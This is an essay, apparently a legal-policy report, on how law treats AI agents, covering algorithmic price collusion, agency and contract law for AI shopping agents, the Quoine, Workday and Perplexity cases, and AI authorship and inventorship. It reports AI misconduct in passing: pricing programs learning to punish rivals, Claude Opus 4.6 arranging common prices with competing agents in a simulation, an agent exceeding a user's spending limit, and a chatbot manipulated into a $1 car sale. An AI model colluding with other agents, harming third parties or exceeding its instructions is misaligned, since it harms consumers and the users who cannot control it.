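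The draft SAFE AI Act would go further by making developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). The Hugging Face incident fits that description almost exactly. The bill would also place government evaluators inside AI companies. As of December 4, it was a discussion draft with one Republican backer, and most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

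Ohm's strict liability proposal might not have made a difference here, because the agents didn't physically hurt anyone and a court would have to read "critical infrastructure" quite broadly to include Hugging Face.

### Matching prices without agreeing

Suppose two gas stations face each other across a road. Each could sell at $3.60 and make a normal profit, but both charge $4.00. If the owners agreed on this over the phone, they have committed a crime. Now suppose they have never spoken. Each owner knows that if one cuts the price, the other will see the sign and follow within the hour, so neither would gain any customers, and both stay at $4.00. American courts generally allow this, because the main federal law on price fixing prohibits agreements and the owners didn't make one.

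The law treats agreeing on a price differently from silently matching it, even though drivers pay the same $4.00 either way. This is partly because a judge can order people to stop making agreements but can't sensibly order a seller to ignore a competitor's prices. Another reason is that people find silent matching hard to sustain, especially when more than a few sellers are involved.

Software may be better than people at colluding without an agreement. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari, Denicolò and Pastorello, 2020) reports the best-known experiment, in which simple pricing programs competed in a simulated market. Each program kept a table of how much profit it expected from each of 15 possible prices, given what everyone had charged in the previous round. It usually chose the price with the highest expected profit but sometimes tried another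 at random, and it updated the table after every round. The programs could not communicate, and nobody had told them to cooperate.

The researchers measured the result as a share of the extra profit available from not competing:

profit gain = (actual profit − competitive profit) ÷ (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

A gain of 0% means full competition, and 100% means that the firms earn as much as a single monopolist would. If a firm would earn $100 under competition and $200 under monopoly, a gain of 85% means it earns $185. With two firms, the average gain was between 70% and 90%, depending on how quickly the programs learned and how much they experimented. In the main example, the gain was about 85% with two firms, 64% with three and 56% with four.

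To find out why prices stayed high, the researchers forced one program to cut its price for a single round. The other program cut its price in response, and over the next several rounds both raised their prices back to the earlier level. The forced cut usually lost money for the firm that made it. Cartels use the same kind of punishment to deter members from undercutting each other, but these programs had never agreed to anything and had learned to punish price cuts by trial and error.

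The experiment was some way from a real market, because the programs typically needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to settle down. At one price change an hour, half a million rounds would take 57 years. Language models have removed this obstacle, because their training covers a good deal about business before they set any prices. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had GPT-4 set prices in a similar market, and prices rose well above the competitive level within 300 rounds. Small changes in the instructions made a large difference. Models charged more when their instructions stressed long-run profit than when their instructions mentioned that lower prices tend to bring more sales. A manager could write either version without thinking about competitors.

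Assad, Clark, Ershov and Xu (2024) studied real gas stations in Germany, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. In places with two or three competing stations, profit margins rose only if all of them had adopted it. The researchers had to use sudden changes in how stations set prices to infer which ones used the software, so the finding is suggestive but not conclusive.

Role substitution gives an easy answer for these programs. A human manager may legally watch a competitor and match its prices, so a program may too. The answer is less clear when the software actually agrees on prices with a competitor. In a simulated vending business run by the testing company Andon Labs in early 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 wrote to competing agents and arranged common prices with them. If a sales manager did that, the company would be guilty too, even if it had forbidden price fixing.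 In 1972, a federal appeals court held Hilton Hotels criminally liable for a purchasing agent who had disobeyed instructions by joining an illegal boycott. An AI agent that ignores the same instructions is not an employee, so prosecutors would again need a person who knew about the agreement.

### From Bob to AB 325

RealPage sells software that recommends rents to landlords. The Justice Department and eight states sued it in August 2024, alleging that competing landlords gave it confidential lease data and that the software used everyone's data to recommend what each should charge. This is very close to Ohlhausen's example of "a guy named Bob" who collects all the competitors' plans. RealPage agreed to settle in November 2025 without admitting wrongdoing. It promised that the software would not use competitors' confidential data when recommending a rent, and that it would train its models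 only on confidential data at least a year old.

The Bob test applies to RealPage only if someone can prove an arrangement among the landlords, who may each buy the same product without ever discussing it. In August 2025 a federal appeals court rejected a case against hotels on the Las Vegas Strip that had each licensed the same pricing software, because the hotels had not pooled confidential information through it and were free to ignore its advice. The judges treated the hotels as companies that had separately hired the same adviser, which is normally legal when the adviser is human.

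California's AB 325, in force since January 1, 2026, regulates the use and distribution of "common pricing algorithms." It defines one as any methodology that two or more people use and that draws on competitors' data to influence a price. Using or distributing one as part of a conspiracy is illegal, as it probably was before. The law now also prohibits using or distributing one while coercing somebody to adopt the price it recommends, even if there is no agreement between competitors. AB 325 also makes it harder for defendants to get a price-fixing case dismissed early, because the complaint no longer has to include facts that tend to rule out independent decisions.

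There were good reasons to go beyond Bob. The test assumes that the vendor's clients know what they are joining, whereas a landlord can switch on a piece of software and never ask where its numbers come from. It also assumes that advice is only advice. A client can ignore Bob, but a vendor can design software so that accepting its price takes one click and rejecting it takes an argument. And Bob could never have recalculated the rent of every apartment in a city overnight. AB 325 isn't limited to confidential data either, so it can apply to a tool that reads only public prices, which a human consultant has always been free to do. (The phrase "any methodology" is broad enough to include Bob with a pencil. In that sense California did not make a special rule for machines, although machines were the reason for it.)

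New York went further with a law on rented homes in October 2025. Landlords who set rents on the recommendation of software that coordinates between them can count as having made an illegal agreement if they acted knowingly or with reckless disregard. Hawley wants to make the same change to hacking law, so that recklessness could be enough without intent.

Neither state has dealt with the programs in the Calvano experiment. AB 325 treats two gas stations that each run their own software, with no shared vendor and no coercion, the same as two owners who watch each other's prices themselves. The economist Joseph Harrington proposed in 2018 to prohibit certain kinds of pricing program instead of looking for an agreement. A court can run a program in a simulated market, cut a rival's price and see whether the program punishes the cut, but it can't directly examine a manager's reasons for keeping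 a price high. If the program does punish the cut, the court can order the company to change it, which answers the old objection that nobody can tell a seller to ignore the competition. It is difficult to decide what to forbid, because a program that answers every price cut with one of its own may be punishing a rival or just competing. A rule that confused the two would keep prices high by forbidding legitimate price cuts.

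## Is a user bound by what an AI agent agrees to?

A user is usually bound by what an AI agent agrees to, and often more firmly than if a human assistant had made the same deal. Most of these agreements are lawful, and the usual dispute is over who has to pay. American law treats software that shops as a tool, not as the equivalent of a human assistant, although people have long made contracts through other people. This protects shops well, but when the software overspends, users are worse off than if a human assistant had done so.

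### What a human assistant can do

Suppose Ana sends her assistant, Ben, to buy a desk chair for at most $300. If Ben buys one for $280, Ana owes the shop $280, because Ben had actual authority. Ben has actual authority if he reasonably believes, from what Ana has communicated, that she wants him to act this way. This test appears in Open Casebook's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts*, taken from the American Law Institute's 2006 Restatement (Third) of Agency, the standard summary of this law.

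Ben may also be able to commit Ana to a $900 chair. Apparent authority depends on the shop reasonably believing that Ben can buy for Ana, and that belief must come from something Ana said or did, not just from Ben's own claim. If she told the shop that Ben does all her buying, she owes $900, even though she privately told Ben to spend no more than $300.

If Ben had neither kind of authority, Ana can still approve the purchase afterwards, which lawyers call ratification. She can do this by telling the shop or by keeping the chair once she knows what it cost.

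In return, Ben has a legal duty to follow Ana's instructions, take reasonable care and tell her what she would want to know. He must also be loyal, so he can't take a secret commission from the shop. If he overspends and Ana has to pay the shop anyway, she can recover her loss from him. If she doesn't have to pay, the shop can sue him, because someone who makes a contract for another person implicitly promises that they have the authority to do so. Unless Ana ratifies the purchase, Ben is responsible for the overspending either way, although he may not have the money.

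### Why software can't take Ben's place

The Restatement treats computer programs as "instrumentalities" of the people who use them and holds that a program can be neither a principal nor an agent. Agency is a relationship between legal persons in which one agrees to act for the other and takes on duties that a court can enforce. A program has no money to pay damages if it breaks a duty. It is perhaps less obvious than it was in 2006 that a program can't agree to act for someone, since current models can accept or refuse a task in plain English, but a model's acceptance still doesn't give Ana anyone to sue.

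By using an app instead of Ben, Ana loses the duty of loyalty he would have owed her. Suppose her shopping app picks a more expensive chair because the shop pays the app's maker a commission. If Ben had taken that commission, she could have made him hand it over. The app itself owes her nothing, so she would have to show that its maker had agreed to act as her agent, which the maker probably denies in its terms of service. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) argues that computer scientists have thought hard about getting software to do what its user wants and no more, but have neglected loyalty and the interests of outsiders who deal with the software. For example, an app can obey Ana's $300 limit and still choose whichever $299 chair pays the best commission.

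The shop also has one fewer person to pursue if the app exceeds its instructions. It can pursue only Ana, because nobody in Ben's position has promised that he had authority.

### The rules that bind the user anyway

Even if software can't be an agent, it can make a contract for someone under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, which every American state except New York has adopted. (New York has its own law on electronic signatures.) Under section 14, two programs can form a contract even if no human knew of or reviewed what they did. A program and a person can also form one.

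The act confusingly calls such programs "electronic agents", but its official comments describe them as tools and make the people who use them responsible for the results. The drafters foresaw that programs might one day learn from experience and act autonomously, and they left courts to adapt the definition if that happened.

Section 10 of the act covers errors, but it does little for Ana. Someone who makes a mistake while dealing with another party's program can cancel if the program gave no chance to prevent or correct the mistake. They must report the mistake promptly, return what they received and not have benefited from it. This helps a person who types 11 instead of 1 on a badly designed website. In Ana's case, her own software made the mistake by choosing the wrong chair, and it probably clicked through a confirmation page. She could still rely on the general law of mistake, which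 mainly helps if the shop had reason to know about the error or if enforcing the contract would be unconscionable.

The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) wrote a more recent set of rules, the *Model Law on Automated Contracting*, which the General Assembly endorsed in December 2024. The Model Law is a template and has legal force only where a country enacts it. The worry behind it, according to a UNCITRAL working paper, is that the output of an AI operating autonomously may be hard to trace to the will of any particular party.

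Under Article 7, if the parties have agreed on a procedure for deciding whose action something is, that procedure governs. Otherwise the action is attributed to the person who uses the system for that purpose. UNCITRAL adds that an unexpected outcome isn't enough by itself to deny that attribution.

Under Article 8, however, the other party can't rely on the AI agent's action if the user could not reasonably have expected it and the other party knew, or should have known, that the user didn't expect it. The parties can agree to a different rule.

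In December 2023, a visitor to a California car dealer's website persuaded its chatbot, as a joke, to agree to sell a new Chevrolet Tahoe for one dollar. Under Article 7, the chatbot's answer would count as the dealer's, but Article 8 would prevent the visitor from claiming the car because the visitor knew that the dealer hadn't expected the chatbot to agree. The same offer from a human salesperson would probably have failed too, because no customer could reasonably believe that the salesperson had authority to make it.

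### A chair for $900

Now suppose Ana uses an AI agent instead of Ben. She tells it to spend at most $300, but it orders a $900 chair that the shop won't take back.

| Treatment | Does Ana owe the shop $900? | Who bears the loss? |
|---|---|---|
| Human assistant | Only if Ana gave the shop reason to think he had authority, or if she ratifies | Ben, unless she ratifies |
| Software as a tool | Yes, unless the law of mistake helps her | Ana, unless she can recover from the software's maker |
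| Model Law | Yes, unless she could not reasonably have expected the order and the shop should have known this | Ana, or the shop if the exception applies |

The tool comparison is the harshest for Ana because it treats the order as if she had placed it herself. Her $300 limit is then a private intention that doesn't affect the contract. The Model Law usually gives the same result, since shops sell $900 chairs every day and this shop had no reason to be suspicious. If the agent had ordered 900 chairs for a private apartment, Ana could probably get out of the order under the Model Law, and perhaps under the American law of mistake as well.

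A good reason to favor the shop is that it can't see Ana's instructions. If a limit set in a private chat could undo a sale, any customer who regretted a purchase could blame their software. Ana also chose the agent, and she could have capped its spending by giving it a $300 prepaid card.

But this only justifies making Ana pay the shop, not leaving her with the loss when the agent's maker was probably in the best position to prevent it. Ben would have had to compensate her because he ignored his instructions. To recover from the maker, Ana must show that it broke a promise in its terms or was careless, and courts are often reluctant to award compensation for purely financial losses caused by carelessness. The simplest remedy would be to make the maker responsible for limits that its product offers to enforce, since a company that advertises a spending cap can reasonably be expected to pay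 when the cap fails.

Paying by credit card may not help either. American law caps a cardholder's liability for unauthorized use at $50, but it defines unauthorized use as use by another *person* who lacks authority. If the software is just Ana's tool, there may be no other person. In Europe this would often matter less, because consumers can usually cancel an online purchase within 14 days without giving a reason.

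Businesses generally have no such right, but they can negotiate their own rules. Under Article 7, two companies could agree in advance that orders above $10,000 count only after a human confirms them. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) is a working draft of standard terms for this kind of trade, written for the European Law Institute. The Institute adopted separate rules for consumers' digital assistants in 2025.

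### When the price was 250 times too high

The best-known case about a contract made between programs is the Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020). Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange, and B2C2 traded on it with software that set its own prices. In April 2017, Quoine failed to update part of its system after changing some passwords. The program that normally supplied market prices stopped placing orders, which left buyers of ether, a cryptocurrency, with almost no other offers.

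B2C2's program found too few orders to work out a market rate, so it offered ether at its fallback price of about 10 bitcoin each, when the going rate was around 0.04. Quoine's software wrongly classified two other customers as unable to cover their loans and automatically bought ether for them at the best price available, which was B2C2's. They paid about 3,092.5 bitcoin for 309.25 ether, which would have cost roughly 12.4 bitcoin at the market rate. Quoine's staff noticed the next day and reversed the trades, and B2C2 sued.

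Quoine argued the trades were void for unilateral mistake, meaning one side was mistaken about the contract and the other knew it. Four of the five judges rejected this. They thought the buyers had been mistaken about how the exchange would work, not about a term of the contract, since their software could read the price. The judges also asked whether B2C2 had known of any mistake. No human at B2C2 had expected the trades, so the judges considered what the person who wrote its program had known.

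WongPartnership's *Singapore Court of Appeal Clarifies Application of Unilateral Mistake in Algorithmic Trading* sets out the court's test, which depends on whether the programmer knew, or should have known, that only a mistaken party would ever accept the program's offer, and acted to take advantage of this. The court considers the programmer's knowledge from the writing of the program until the contract, so B2C2 would have lost if its programmer had learned of the fault in time and left the program running. The judges accepted that the programmer had chosen the price as a safeguard and had not planned to exploit anyone's mistake. Quoine therefore had to compensate B2C2 for reversing the trades.

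The majority relied on B2C2's program being deterministic, meaning that it always did the same thing in the same circumstances. RPC's *Singapore Court of Appeal issues landmark decision in first cryptocurrency related trial* explains that the judges looked to the programmer because such algorithms work within limits that the programmer has set. A court could ask why somebody at B2C2 had chosen the number 10.

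It's hard to see how the test could work for an agent that runs on a language model. Suppose a trading firm tells an agent to sell ether for as much as it can get. The agent sees that the other offers have disappeared, writes in its notes that the exchange is probably broken, and asks for 10 bitcoin. No person chose that price. The "programmer" might be the company that trained the model, the company that built the agent or the employee who typed the instruction. None of them knew about the mistake, so on a literal reading of *Quoine* the firm keeps the money.

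If a human trader made a deal knowing that it rested on a mistake, the firm probably could not keep it, because under agency law an agent's knowledge about a transaction generally counts as the principal's. If the software is only a tool, the firm has no agent whose knowledge could count. Firms would then have a reason to leave such decisions to software and ask it as few questions as possible.

The dissenting judge, Jonathan Mance, had a better approach for these systems. He would have asked what an honest and reasonable trader would have thought on learning of the trades, and he believed such a trader would have seen at once that something had gone badly wrong. This is role substitution, since it puts a human trader in the program's place. Article 8 of the Model Law could lead to the same result, because a party can't rely on the bargain if it should have known that the other side was surprised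 by it.

The majority's approach lets traders rely on completed trades, and Quoine's own terms made filled orders irreversible. Markets also produce strange prices without anyone making a mistake, and a court looking back may find an error more obvious than it was at the time. But these seem like weak objections to Mance's test when the price was 250 times the market price, and the test could be limited to prices that no honest trader would defend.

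### A software vendor as the employer's agent

A company that supplies software can be a legal agent, even though the software itself can't. This mattered in *Mobley v. Workday*, a hiring case. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than 100 jobs through employers' websites that used Workday's screening tools, and that every application failed. One rejection came less than an hour after he applied at 12:55 a.m.

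Federal discrimination laws define an employer to include "any agent of" one, so they may cover Workday even though it wasn't hiring for itself. In July 2024, the Northern District of California allowed *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.* to continue on this theory, because an employer can't avoid the law by handing its hiring to someone else. According to Proskauer's *Job Applicant's Algorithmic Bias Discrimination Lawsuit Survives Motion to Dismiss*, Judge Rita Lin found it plausible that employers had delegated to Workday their traditional job of rejecting applicants or advancing them to an interview.

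Judge Lin openly used role substitution. A recruitment firm whose staff read résumés and rejected people would be an agent, and the judge saw no reason to treat a firm differently because its software did the reading. The judge distinguished this from software that mechanically applies an employer's own criteria, as a spreadsheet does. That distinction seems right, but it will be hard to apply when customers can adjust how the software ranks people.

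Agency law normally makes the principal responsible for what the agent does, but this ruling uses it to make the agent liable in its own right. The agent here is the vendor, which can owe duties and pay damages, so this avoids the problem Ana had with her app. It also helped Mobley that he didn't need to prove intent for every claim. The judge dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination but kept those about disparate impact. Disparate impact means that a practice disadvantages a protected group without a good enough reason, whatever anyone intended.

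Workday has not lost the case, and no court has found that its software discriminated. In May 2025, Judge Lin let applicants aged 40 and over join the age claim as a group, and more than 15,000 have done so. Miller (2026) reports in *Workday must face nationwide discrimination claims over AI tools* that in June 2026 the judge ruled that Workday must face nationwide claims under California's own discrimination law, because applicants had sufficiently alleged that it took part in the misconduct from its California headquarters.

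On November 10, 2026, Workday asked Judge Lin to break up the age group and refuse to certify any others. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) reports that Workday calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". Workday argues that recruiters at each employer chose whom to reject, so a court would have to decide separately for each job whether Workday was an agent. It also says there is no evidence that its AI scored most of the 15,000.

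Workday points out that applicants report the same results, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had switched on one of the disputed features as from nearly 500 that had not. This argument is weaker than it looks, because people who join a lawsuit about rejection will mostly have been rejected everywhere, so we can't tell from their results whether the features made rejection more likely. Workday has a stronger argument about differences between employers. If one company followed the software's ranking and another ignored it, Workday may have been an agent of the first but hardly of the second. Judge Lin will hear both motions on March 9, 2027.

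### Can a user let an AI agent into someone else's site?

Amazon's dispute with Perplexity raises a different problem about delegation, because the user wanted the agent on Amazon's site but Amazon didn't. Amazon won an injunction against Perplexity's shopping browser, Comet, but an appeals court has since overturned it.

Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) explains that the trial judge had relied on a 2016 case, *Facebook v. Power Ventures*. Power Ventures kept sending messages through Facebook users' accounts, with their permission, after Facebook told it to stop. The judges in that case imagined someone who borrows a friend's key to a safe deposit box and visits the bank carrying a shotgun. The bank can throw that person out even if the friend has given permission to open the box.

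On August 4, 2026, the Ninth Circuit avoided that question in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc* (2026) by deciding that Perplexity had probably never accessed Amazon's computers. When a customer turns on Comet's AI assistant, it takes screenshots on the customer's own computer and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions. Perplexity's servers don't communicate directly with Amazon's. The federal hacking law punishes "whoever" accesses a computer without authorization, which the judges took to mean a person or company. They called the assistant "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes", so the customer was the one who accessed Amazon.

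This argument is less convincing if we replace the assistant with people. Suppose Perplexity employed 1,000 shoppers who watched customers' screens and remotely operated their browsers. Most of us would say that Perplexity's staff were using Amazon, and *Power Ventures* would look like a strong precedent against Perplexity. The judges' concern about customers was a better reason. If Perplexity was committing a crime, anyone who asked it to buy toothpaste might be guilty of helping, and the judges doubted that Congress had wanted this. They also said that courts should interpret ambiguous criminal laws narrowly.

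Perplexity had argued that any intent the assistant has should count as the user's. That argument helped Perplexity against Amazon, but it would also make the $900 chair Ana's choice. The judges did not rule on that argument. They ruled only on "access" under the hacking laws. They left open whether Perplexity could be liable for the assistant's actions in other ways, such as under tort law, and whether a company that controlled its agent more closely could be the one accessing the site.

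Amazon asked for a rehearing, arguing that website owners are best placed to guard against AI agents that behave unpredictably (MLex, 2026). The court refused on September 10, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). Constantin (2026), in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, reports that Amazon then filed an amended complaint in the trial court on September 21, accusing Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that its own servers contradicted. The accusation could matter a great deal, because the appeals court's ruling depends on how the software works and covers only the facts the judges had before them.

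Amazon now relies on contract law more than hacking law. The appeals court had noted that Amazon could still control access through its terms of service. In September, Amazon blocked Muse, an AI assistant from Meta. Constantin reports that Muse's users saw a popup saying that letting in an agent Amazon had not approved broke the conditions they had accepted as customers. If that is right, a customer who sends an unapproved agent to Amazon may be in breach of contract, even though neither the customer nor the agent's maker has hacked anything.

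## Can an AI be an author or an inventor?

Under American law, someone who uses an AI to make a picture often isn't its author, and in those cases anyone may copy the picture. The rule is different for purchases. When an AI agent buys a chair, the law treats the agent as a tool and its user as the buyer.

Nearly every country that has considered the matter agrees that an AI can't be an author or an inventor. They disagree about whether a human can be one instead. (Whether a company may copy other people's works to train the AI is a separate question.)

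### The Creativity Machine

Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist, built an AI system called the Creativity Machine. It generated a picture that he titled *A Recent Entrance to Paradise*, and he applied to register it with the U.S. Copyright Office. Copyright arises automatically when someone creates a work, but American owners generally have to register before they can sue. Thaler named the machine as the author and himself as the owner. According to the *Thaler Appendix to Appeal* (2024), he explained his claim in the application as "Ownership of the Machine". The Office refused because no human had created the picture.

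Thaler repeatedly told the Copyright Office that an AI had generated the picture autonomously, though he could have named himself as the author and not mentioned the machine. Ryan Abbott, his lawyer in the appeal, wants courts to judge some machines by the standard of a reasonable person.

Thaler lost *Thaler v. Perlmutter* in the D.C. Circuit in March 2025. The Copyright Act of 1976 doesn't define "author", so the judges looked at what its provisions imply about authors. An author owns the copyright as soon as the work exists, so an author must be able to own property. Copyright usually lasts for the author's life plus 70 years, and some rights then pass to a widow, widower or children. Transferring a copyright requires a signature, and joint authors must intend to merge their contributions. The judges noted that replacing "author" with "machine" throughout the Act would imply that machines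 have widows, nationalities and states of mind. Where the Act mentions machines, it treats them as things that people own, use and repair.

This was role substitution in reverse: with the AI in the person's place, the statute stopped making sense.

A company can be an author even though, like a machine, it can't have a surviving spouse. If an employee writes something as part of the job, the employer is "considered the author" under the work-made-for-hire rule. Thaler argued that the machine was in effect his employee. The judges replied that the word "considered" lets an employer take over a human's authorship, so a human must be the author first. Thaler objected that companies can register works without naming any human who contributed. That is a fair point about registration, but until recently a human almost always had contributed.

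The judges conceded that no single provision on their list is essential. In the nineteenth century, for example, copyright protected married women's books even though the law did not let the women own the copyrights. The argument depends on all the provisions together, and on the Copyright Office's explicit human-author rule, which dates from 1973. It is convincing as a reading of a 1976 statute, but Congress had much simpler machines in mind. A commission that Congress set up in 1974 compared the computer to a camera or a typewriter and called it an "inert instrument" that does only what people direct it to do. That description was reasonable then, but it doesn't fit a system that composes a picture without being asked for one.

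Thaler also argued that he was the author himself, because he had built and used the machine. The court refused to consider that argument because he hadn't raised it with the Copyright Office. It also didn't decide whether the Constitution requires a human author.

On March 2, 2026, the Supreme Court declined to hear the case. The refusal sets no precedent and doesn't mean the justices agree with the ruling. Other appeals courts can disagree, and the ruling doesn't settle how much a human must contribute. Wolters Kluwer's *Thaler v. Perlmutter* welcomes the decision but expects it to have little practical effect, since people can still claim works they make with an AI's help.

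### How much must a person contribute?

Most people who make pictures with AI type a description of what they want. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence Part 2* (2025) concluded that, with the technology then available, such prompts don't give users enough control over the result to make them its authors.

The Copyright Office asked Google's Gemini for a photograph of a cat in glasses and a robe, smoking a pipe and reading the Sunday newspaper. The prompt also specified the weather, the lighting and "highly detailed wood". Gemini left out the wood and filled in what the prompt hadn't specified, including the cat's breed, pose and expression, and a human hand holding the newspaper. The same prompt produced a very different image when the Office ran it again. Copyright protects the way someone expresses an idea but not the idea itself, and in the Office's view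 the user had supplied only the idea.

Here is how the Office's approach would apply to that cat at several levels of human effort:

| What the person does | What American copyright protects |
|---|---|
| Lets the software make the picture unprompted | Nothing |
| Writes one detailed prompt | Nothing in the picture, though possibly the prompt itself |
| Tries 600 prompts and keeps the best result | Still nothing in the picture |
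| Draws the cat and asks the software to make it look real | Whatever remains visible of the drawing |
| Repaints or regenerates chosen parts of the picture | The person's changes, if they are creative enough |
| Puts the picture in a comic with a story they wrote | The story and the arrangement, but not the picture |
| Paints the cat and uses AI only to sharpen the image | The whole picture |

Several of these rows come from real applications. The artist Kris Kashtanova drew a masked face with roses growing from it and had an AI render it in three dimensions. The Office registered the work, but only for the human drawing still perceptible in the result. It had earlier registered a comic book, *Zarya of the Dawn*, for the text and layout but not the AI-generated images. The country singer Randy Travis, who has limited speech after a stroke, released a song in which software turned another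 singer's performance into Travis's voice. The Office registered that recording without difficulty because a human had supplied the phrasing and the AI only changed how it sounded.

Partial protection can be worth very little. Reprinting the whole cat comic would infringe its copyright, but printing the cat on T-shirts probably wouldn't.

The Office compares a user to a client who commissions a painting. Even if the client gives detailed instructions and rejects several versions, the painter, not the client, is the author. If an AI takes the painter's place, the client has done no more than before, and nobody holds the authorship that the painter would have had.

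People who want protection for AI images prefer to compare the software to a camera. In 1884, the Supreme Court upheld a photographer's copyright in a portrait of Oscar Wilde because the photographer had arranged the pose, costume and light. The comparison has an obvious weakness because a camera records the scene in front of it and doesn't add a human hand that wasn't there. But photographers don't control everything either. The Copyright Office accepts that someone who leaves a camera in a forest may own the copyright in a picture of whatever animal walks past, because that person chose the angle, location and exposure. It says that protection depends on how much control the person had, not on whether the result was predictable.

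That seems right in principle, but copyright requires very little creativity from photographers. A tourist who points a phone at a cathedral and taps the screen usually gets a copyright. It is hard to explain why the tourist did more than someone who spent a week writing prompts.

### Jason Allen's 624 prompts

Jason Allen is trying to persuade a federal court in Colorado that writing prompts can be enough to make someone the author of an AI-generated image. In 2022 he used the image generator Midjourney to make *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial*, which won a state fair art competition. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Defendants' Response to Plaintiff's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the government's account of his attempt to register it. Allen said he entered prompts at least 624 times, picked an image, touched it up in Photoshop and enlarged it. The Office agreed that his edits added some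 creative authorship and offered to register them if he gave up any claim to the parts Midjourney had generated. Allen declined, so he got no registration at all.

The government argues that copyright doesn't reward effort, and that an art collector who rejects 623 paintings and buys the next one hasn't painted it. It adds that nothing in the record suggests that the first 623 prompts affected how Midjourney processed the last one, so Allen could only accept each image or try again. But by the government's own account, Allen also used a feature that produces four new images resembling one the user has chosen. This feature lets a user build on an earlier result, although the user still doesn't decide how the new images will differ.

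Both sides in *Allen v. Perlmutter* have asked the judge to decide the case without a trial. Law360, which tracks the case, listed no ruling as of June 2026.

Even a clear win for the government might not matter for long. The brief says the case does not concern newer models, released since early 2025, that let people edit an image step by step in plain English. A user can now ask for a paw in place of the cat's human hand and leave most of the picture unchanged. After 50 such requests, much of the picture may reflect the user's decisions. The Office has said it might reach a different conclusion if users gained more control. Such a user seems to have a decent claim, at least to the combination of choices, although the software would still determine what the fur on the paw looks like.

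### China and Britain

The Beijing Internet Court was more generous in *Li v. Liu* in November 2023. Li had used the image generator Stable Diffusion to make a picture of a young woman, and Liu published it without permission. As the U.S. Copyright Office recounts, the judges held that Li's choice of more than 150 prompts, along with later adjustments, made the picture an intellectual achievement that expressed Li's personality. (The 150 were mostly short descriptive terms, not separate attempts, so the number isn't comparable with Allen's 624.)

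The Beijing judges agreed with the D.C. Circuit that an author must be human. Unlike the U.S. Copyright Office, they thought a user could become the author by choosing and adjusting prompts. The decision doesn't bind other Chinese courts.

Britain has had a special rule since 1988 for computer-generated works that have no human author. Section 9(3) of the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act defines the author as the person who made "the arrangements necessary for the creation of the work". The copyright lasts 50 years from when the work is made, which is usually much less than a human author's life plus 70 years. Hong Kong, India and New Zealand have similar provisions.

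It is unclear who counts as the author under section 9(3). RPC's *UK Government's report on copyright and AI* predicts that it will usually be the person who types the prompt. But the company that trained the model also made arrangements necessary to create the work. In a 2006 case about a video game, an English judge treated the programmer as the author of the images on the screen, not the player whose moves produced them. If courts followed that approach for AI, an AI company might own everything its customers generated, unless its terms of service gave the rights away. Courts also normally judge originality by the author's own creative choices, and it is unclear whether a work with no human author contains any.

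The British government now wants to repeal section 9(3). It published its *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* in March 2026, and RPC notes that 78% of online respondents to the consultation opposed keeping the protection. But Mishcon de Reya's *Copyright and AI* (2026) says the government has put off the decision while it monitors developments, so the provision appears to remain law for now. Repeal might change little in practice. According to Mondaq's *UK Government report on copyright and AI concludes more evidence is needed*, the consultation showed that few people rely on the provision.

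### DABUS and the inventor

A patent gives its owner the exclusive right to an invention, usually for about 20 years, in return for publishing how the invention works. Thaler tested patent law too. He said that another of his AI systems, DABUS, had invented both a food container with an unusual surface and a flashing light for emergencies, and he applied for patents around the world naming DABUS as the inventor.

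The American patent case was simpler than the copyright case. The Patent Act defines an inventor as an "individual", and in *Thaler v. Vidal* (2022) the Federal Circuit, which hears patent appeals, held that this means a human being. The Supreme Court declined to review that decision as well. South Africa did grant a patent that named DABUS as the inventor, but it doesn't examine whether an invention deserves a patent before granting one.

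The UK Supreme Court also ruled against Thaler in December 2023, holding that an inventor must be a person under the Patents Act 1977. Thaler had argued too that he owned DABUS's inventions because he owned DABUS, much as a farmer owns a cow's calf. The judges answered that this kind of rule applies to physical things, not ideas. They added that the case might well have ended differently if Thaler had claimed to be the inventor himself and described DABUS as a sophisticated tool.

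The American patent office (USPTO) has since adopted the tool description for all applicants. Its *Revised Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions* (November 28, 2025) compares AI systems to laboratory equipment and research databases. Examiners must reject any application that lists an AI as an inventor. If one person worked with an AI, that person must have conceived the invention, which under the case law means having a "definite and permanent idea of the complete and operative invention" rather than just a general goal or a research plan.

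Rich and Borella (2025) see the new guidance as a change of emphasis that followed a change of administration, encouraging examiners to grant patents more readily under the same case law. The guidance could still make some inventions harder to patent. Suppose two engineers each think of half of a new pump. They are joint inventors because each contributed significantly. If an AI had thought of one half instead, the remaining engineer could have qualified under the 2024 guidance by making a significant contribution. The USPTO has withdrawn that test for a person working alone with an AI, reasoning that software can't be a joint inventor. The engineer would no longer qualify, because she would need to have conceived the whole pump.

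### What if nobody conceived it?

AI systems now make research discoveries, so the problem of inventions with no human inventor is no longer limited to Thaler's test case. Suppose a chemist asks an AI for a molecule that blocks a certain protein. The AI replies with a formula and a way to make it, and the molecule works.

If a colleague had handed over the same formula, the colleague would be the inventor, and a patent that named only the chemist would be invalid. If the AI counts as laboratory equipment, the chemist has no rival inventor. But the chemist must still have conceived the molecule, and had only a goal before reading the AI's answer. The USPTO points out that inventors may use other people's ideas and remain inventors. That is easier to accept when someone borrows an idea for one part of an invention than when, as here, the AI supplied all of it.

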